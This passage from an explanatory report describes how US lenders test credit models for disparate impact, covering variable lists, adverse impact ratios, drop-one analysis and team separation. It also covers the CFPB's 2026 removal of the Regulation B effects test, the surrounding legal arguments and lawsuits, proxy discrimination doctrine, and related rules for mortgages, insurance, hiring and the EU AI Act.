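The team then checks the model's variables for protected characteristics and judges whether each variable is intuitively related to creditworthiness. Analysts also check which variables correlate strongly with membership of a protected group. A former regulator said that lenders often sort variables into a red list that modellers may not use, a yellow list that needs more analysis, and a green list of variables with a clear and defensible link to credit.

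For high-risk models, the team also compares results across groups, often using the adverse impact ratio. A lawyer described another check, in which the lender compares each group's predicted default rate with its past default rate. The lender considers the model low risk if it does not widen the historical gap between groups.

The table applies these checks to the invented lender. The last column covers the variation from the first section in which three quarters of each group have a long account history, but that history still does not predict repayment in group B.

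| Check | Original lender | Long histories equally common |
|---|---|---|
| Intuitive link to repayment | Yes | Yes |
| Correlation with group membership | 0.42 | 0 |
| Adverse impact ratio | 0.33 | 1 |
| Group A's predicted and actual default rates | 15.9% and 17.5% | 18% and 17.5% |
| Group B's predicted and actual default rates | 26.3% and 20% | 18% and 20% |

The original lender would fail every check except the first. That check relies on the kind of expert judgement that has worked poorly in educational testing. In the variation, account history would pass every check. None of the checks participants described tests whether a variable predicts repayment equally well in each group.

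Lenders also test for fewer groups than the law protects. One engineer said testing mostly covered race and sex because regulators seemed satisfied with that. This leaves out age, which correlates much more strongly than race with many items in credit records. For race, lenders mostly rely on estimates from surnames and addresses, although the rules allow them to ask applicants directly to test their own compliance. Black and colleagues think that regulators' acceptance of the estimates has discouraged lenders from collecting better data.

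### What lenders do about a disparity

Most participants said their main remedy was drop-one analysis. The team removes one variable, retrains the model and checks whether the disparity has shrunk without too much loss of performance. It then puts the variable back and tries the next one. An engineer who had also worked as a regulator called this an "old school method" that no longer works. Drop-one analysis leaves substitutes for the removed variable in place. It also only removes information, so it could never lead the invented lender to add rent records.

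A few participants said their firms ran much larger searches, comparing thousands of models and accepting a performance loss of 1% or 2%. Some other firms accepted no loss. One participant had heard modellers argue that a change of 0.000001 in AUC was meaningful. If a lender tests a model on 9,000 borrowers who repaid and 1,000 who defaulted, there are 9 million pairs of one borrower from each group to rank. A drop of 0.000001 in AUC means the model ranks nine more of those pairs incorrectly.

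Two participants thought this strictness was inconsistent. A model's performance drifts as the economy and customers change, and lenders may let it fall by 2.5% or 5% before retraining it. They could accept a similar loss to reduce a disparity, but business executives usually decide, and they can overrule the fair lending team if they think a fairer model costs too much.

Regulators have never officially said how large a disparity is too large, or how much performance a lender should give up to reduce it. Participants disagreed about whether the lack of a threshold helped. Some firms used the freedom to try newer methods, while others did as little as they thought an examiner would accept and focused on documents justifying the existing model. One lawyer's firm often did no statistical testing of models built from ordinary credit data, partly because it was not sure what it would change.

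### Keeping group data away from modellers

Many lenders let only the fair lending team see demographic data, so that nobody can build race into a model. At some firms, modellers cannot see the test results either. One engineer said the fair lending team would tell modellers to change a model without saying what was wrong with it.

This might have worked when models were small and easy to rebuild. With larger models, participants described long exchanges between the modellers, who knew how the model worked but not which groups it disadvantaged, and the fair lending team, who knew the reverse. Another engineer left a job partly because of this arrangement.

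Some firms have started to relax the separation. At one, modellers build the best model they can, and the same team then tests it for disparities. Another firm gives modellers a tool that estimates a model's bias without showing them anyone's race. The firm limits how often they can use the tool, because someone who ran it 150 times with small changes could work out much of the hidden information.

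### Why fixing a disparity can look like discrimination

Lenders separate the teams because they see a conflict between the rules on disparate treatment and disparate impact. A lender has to know or estimate people's race to find out whether a neutral rule disadvantages a racial group. If it then changes the model because of what it found, someone could argue that it acted on the basis of race. A lender that never tests for disparities is safer from that accusation, but it won't find any that exist.

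How much legal risk lenders see depends on when they use the group data.

| Use of group data | What participants reported |
|---|---|
| Testing a finished model | Standard practice for high-risk models, usually by a separate team |
| Choosing among finished models | Several were comfortable with this |
| Adjusting a model during training | Many firms avoided it, though one engineer's firm had used it and found it far more effective than drop-one analysis |

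One lawyer said that people in the industry do not believe they are legally allowed to use demographic data to build a model, even to reduce discrimination. Black and colleagues disagree with that reading of the law but do not argue the point in this study.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator of consumer lending, has moved closer to the cautious view. In *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), it argues that liability for disparate impact pushes lenders to balance results by race, and so to treat similar people differently. It cites *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*, the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against race-based college admissions. Opponents reply that the case was about admissions, where accepting one applicant means rejecting another, while a lender can approve everyone who is likely to repay. They also complain that the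 agency gave no examples of lenders balancing results by race.

The disagreement is about whether choosing a neutral rule partly for its effect on racial groups counts as treating individuals by race. Suppose the invented lender replaces account history with rent records after seeing the results for group B. Some people in group A would lose a loan they could have had under the old rule, but the reason would be that they had paid their rent late. The lender would apply the same rule to everyone and make better predictions. This is much easier to defend than using a different cut-off for each group, but the lender would still have looked at group membership before choosing the rule.

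### The 2026 change to US credit rules

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibits lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. The CFPB applies it through Regulation B, which for decades included an "effects test" for disparate impact. To pass, a practice had to meet a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well in a less harmful way.

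The official commentary gave the example of requiring a minimum income for an overdraft. This requirement could exclude more women and minority applicants, but it would probably be lawful if income was clearly related to creditworthiness for that amount of credit.

In April 2026 the CFPB published a final rule removing the effects test. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, a legal blog, the change took effect on 21 July 2026.

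Regulation B still covers some proxies. Under the new commentary, a neutral criterion is unlawful if it functions as a proxy and the lender "designed or applied" it to advantage or disadvantage people because of a protected characteristic. A lender that chose zip codes to exclude Black applicants would therefore break the rule. But if an algorithm picked the zip codes and no one intended to exclude Black applicants, the lender probably would not break it, however closely the zip codes tracked race.

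The change makes a large difference to the invented lender. Under the old test, a rejected applicant from group B could point to the adverse impact ratio of 0.33. The lender would reply that account history predicts repayment across all borrowers. The applicant could then make a strong case by showing that rent records predict repayment better and produce equal approval rates. Under the new rule, the applicant would have to show that the lender used account history in order to disadvantage group B.

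Some lenders asked the CFPB to confirm that they may keep estimating applicants' race to test for disparities, since other laws still require them to avoid disparate impact. The agency declined, saying that such guidance would be too detailed for a regulation and that it had no authority over those other laws. It also left the courts to decide whether a statistical gap alone could prove disparate treatment. Lenders may therefore worry about what their tests could reveal. A lawyer had already told Black and colleagues that testing when the law doesn't require it could add to a firm's legal risk.

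The interviews suggest that lenders could do less testing as a result. Participants said regular examinations by regulators motivated their work more than the threat of lawsuits. Examiners can inspect a lender without waiting for a complaint, which is unusual in civil rights law. The agency that enforces the federal ban on employment discrimination, for example, relies almost entirely on complaints. Before it changed the rule, the CFPB announced in a memo that it would no longer act on statistical evidence alone, and it then largely stopped reviewing lenders for disparate impact.

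### Does the statute still cover disparate impact?

The CFPB can change its own regulation but not the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Act covers disparate impact. The table lists the main arguments in the CFPB rule and in the comments opposing it.

| Issue | The CFPB's argument | Opponents' argument |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of the Act | It bans discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics and does not mention effects | The Supreme Court used the same phrase when it first recognised disparate impact in employment law in 1971 |
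| Comparison with housing law | The Fair Housing Act contains a phrase about effects, "otherwise make unavailable" | The Court also found disparate impact in a section of that Act without such a phrase |
| Congress's intentions | Committee reports cannot override the text | A 1976 Senate report said that courts could consider the effects of a lender's practices |
| Extra damages for intentional violations | Intentional acts can be more or less deliberate | The provision implies that some violations are unintentional |

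Housing law is the hardest comparison for the CFPB, because the relevant section covers home loans and has wording similar to the credit Act's. The agency replies that the housing section is next to an exemption for property appraisers, which the credit Act lacks, and that this exemption would serve no purpose unless housing law covered disparate impact.

The lower courts have mostly favoured the opponents, but few have closely examined whether the Act covers disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts found that it does, though the Supreme Court later set aside one of those decisions on other grounds. Two more assumed that it does without deciding. The CFPB argues that none of the four properly analysed the Act's wording.

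Lawsuits against the new rule may provide the answer. In May 2026 two advocacy organisations sued in Washington with BLDS and SolasAI, companies that help lenders test for discrimination. They did not ask the judge to suspend the rule during the case, and the two sides will exchange written arguments until 12 January 2027. Consumer Finance Monitor expects the case to reach the Supreme Court eventually and thinks the conservative majority may well side with the agency. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a second suit in federal court in Boston in October.

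### Proxies after the admissions ruling

In *Students for Fair Admissions*, the Supreme Court warned that "what cannot be done directly cannot be done indirectly", so a university may not use a proxy for race to get around the ban on race-based admissions. Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, points out that universities may still consider family income or languages spoken, although both correlate with race. Whether using such factors is legal depends on whether the university chose them in order to select by race, which is hard to prove.

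The federal government applies this reasoning to measures meant to help disadvantaged groups as well as those meant to exclude them. In guidance issued in July 2025, the Justice Department warned organisations that receive federal money against using neutral criteria, such as "lived experience" or location, as intentional substitutes for race or sex. The guidance is not legally binding, as DLA Piper's *DOJ memo provides guidance on prohibited discrimination practices for federal contractors* (2025) notes, but it indicates how the department will interpret the law.

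Fagan argues that the law has no clear test for proxies and proposes one that does not depend on intent. In one example, a bank cannot legally refuse to lend to people because they are divorced, but its model uses surname changes and the number of joint bank accounts, which predict default only because they indicate who is divorced.

Under Fagan's test, if two models are equally accurate, the bank must use the one whose features have less total proxy power. If the model with weaker proxies is slightly less accurate, lawmakers could decide the choice by capping proxy power. Fagan would have plaintiffs search for a better model, provided they can get data to test it, because defendants have little reason to search hard. The fair lending interviews partly support this. Regulators got lenders to search, but many participants described searches designed mainly to satisfy an examiner.

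The test would work well for the original invented lender, because rent records are not a proxy for group membership and predict repayment better than account history. But like other tests for proxies, it would miss the problem if long account histories were equally common in both groups.

Fagan's argument about lending relies on the part of the Regulation B commentary that the CFPB has since deleted. For most consumer loans, the proposal would now need new legislation or a court ruling that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers disparate impact.

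### Mortgages, insurance and hiring

Mortgage lenders still have to consider disparate impact, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act covers it. A 2025 executive order directs federal agencies to avoid using disparate impact wherever possible, but it does not change that law or prevent private lawsuits. State rules can also be stricter than federal ones. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* lists California, Massachusetts and New Jersey among the states with strict rules against discrimination. A bank that lends nationally may therefore keep testing its models, even for loans no longer subject to a federal disparate impact test.

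States are the main regulators of insurance. Colorado passed a law in 2021 that bars insurers from using outside consumer data or predictive models in ways that unfairly discriminate by race, sex and several other characteristics. One participant in the fair lending study had not seen regular bias testing in insurance and did not expect companies to start unless they were required to.

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an independent bias audit every year. The audits compare how often a tool selects or favourably scores people of different sexes and of different races or ethnicities. They would detect a large difference in selection rates but not a feature that predicts job performance in only one group. Black and colleagues cite several studies that looked for weaknesses in the law to explain why it has had little effect.

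### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act classifies certain uses of AI as "high-risk", including credit scoring, hiring and decisions about public benefits. Developers of these systems must examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take steps to correct them. EU equality law covers indirect discrimination, which is similar to disparate impact, so a developer cannot meet this duty just by leaving out protected attributes.

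Ceccon and colleagues note that the rules leave open how developers should do this. The Act emphasises representative data, but in their experiments, having too few people from a disadvantaged group in the training data did less harm than biased labels combined with strong proxies. A developer could therefore collect balanced data and still miss the more serious problem. The researchers propose a "data bias profile" that measures each kind of bias separately, though they describe it as preliminary.

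The EU amended its AI Act in July 2026 through a regulation called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment delays the duties for high-risk AI systems to 2027 and 2028 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

| Type of system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as credit scoring and hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

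The amendment also makes it easier to test for bias by giving European companies clearer permission to use sensitive data. EU privacy law tightly restricts the use of such data, which include ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. The original Act let developers of high-risk systems use them to find and correct bias, under strict conditions. According to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, the amendment extends this permission, but only for data that are "strictly necessary". The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, the same month that the federal effects test ended for American lenders.

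Even with this permission, a European lender that has never recorded its customers' ethnicity would have to ask them or estimate it, and show that it could not test for bias with less sensitive information. Sex and age are not on the privacy law's list of sensitive data, so a lender would face far fewer restrictions in testing whether account history works differently for young and old applicants.
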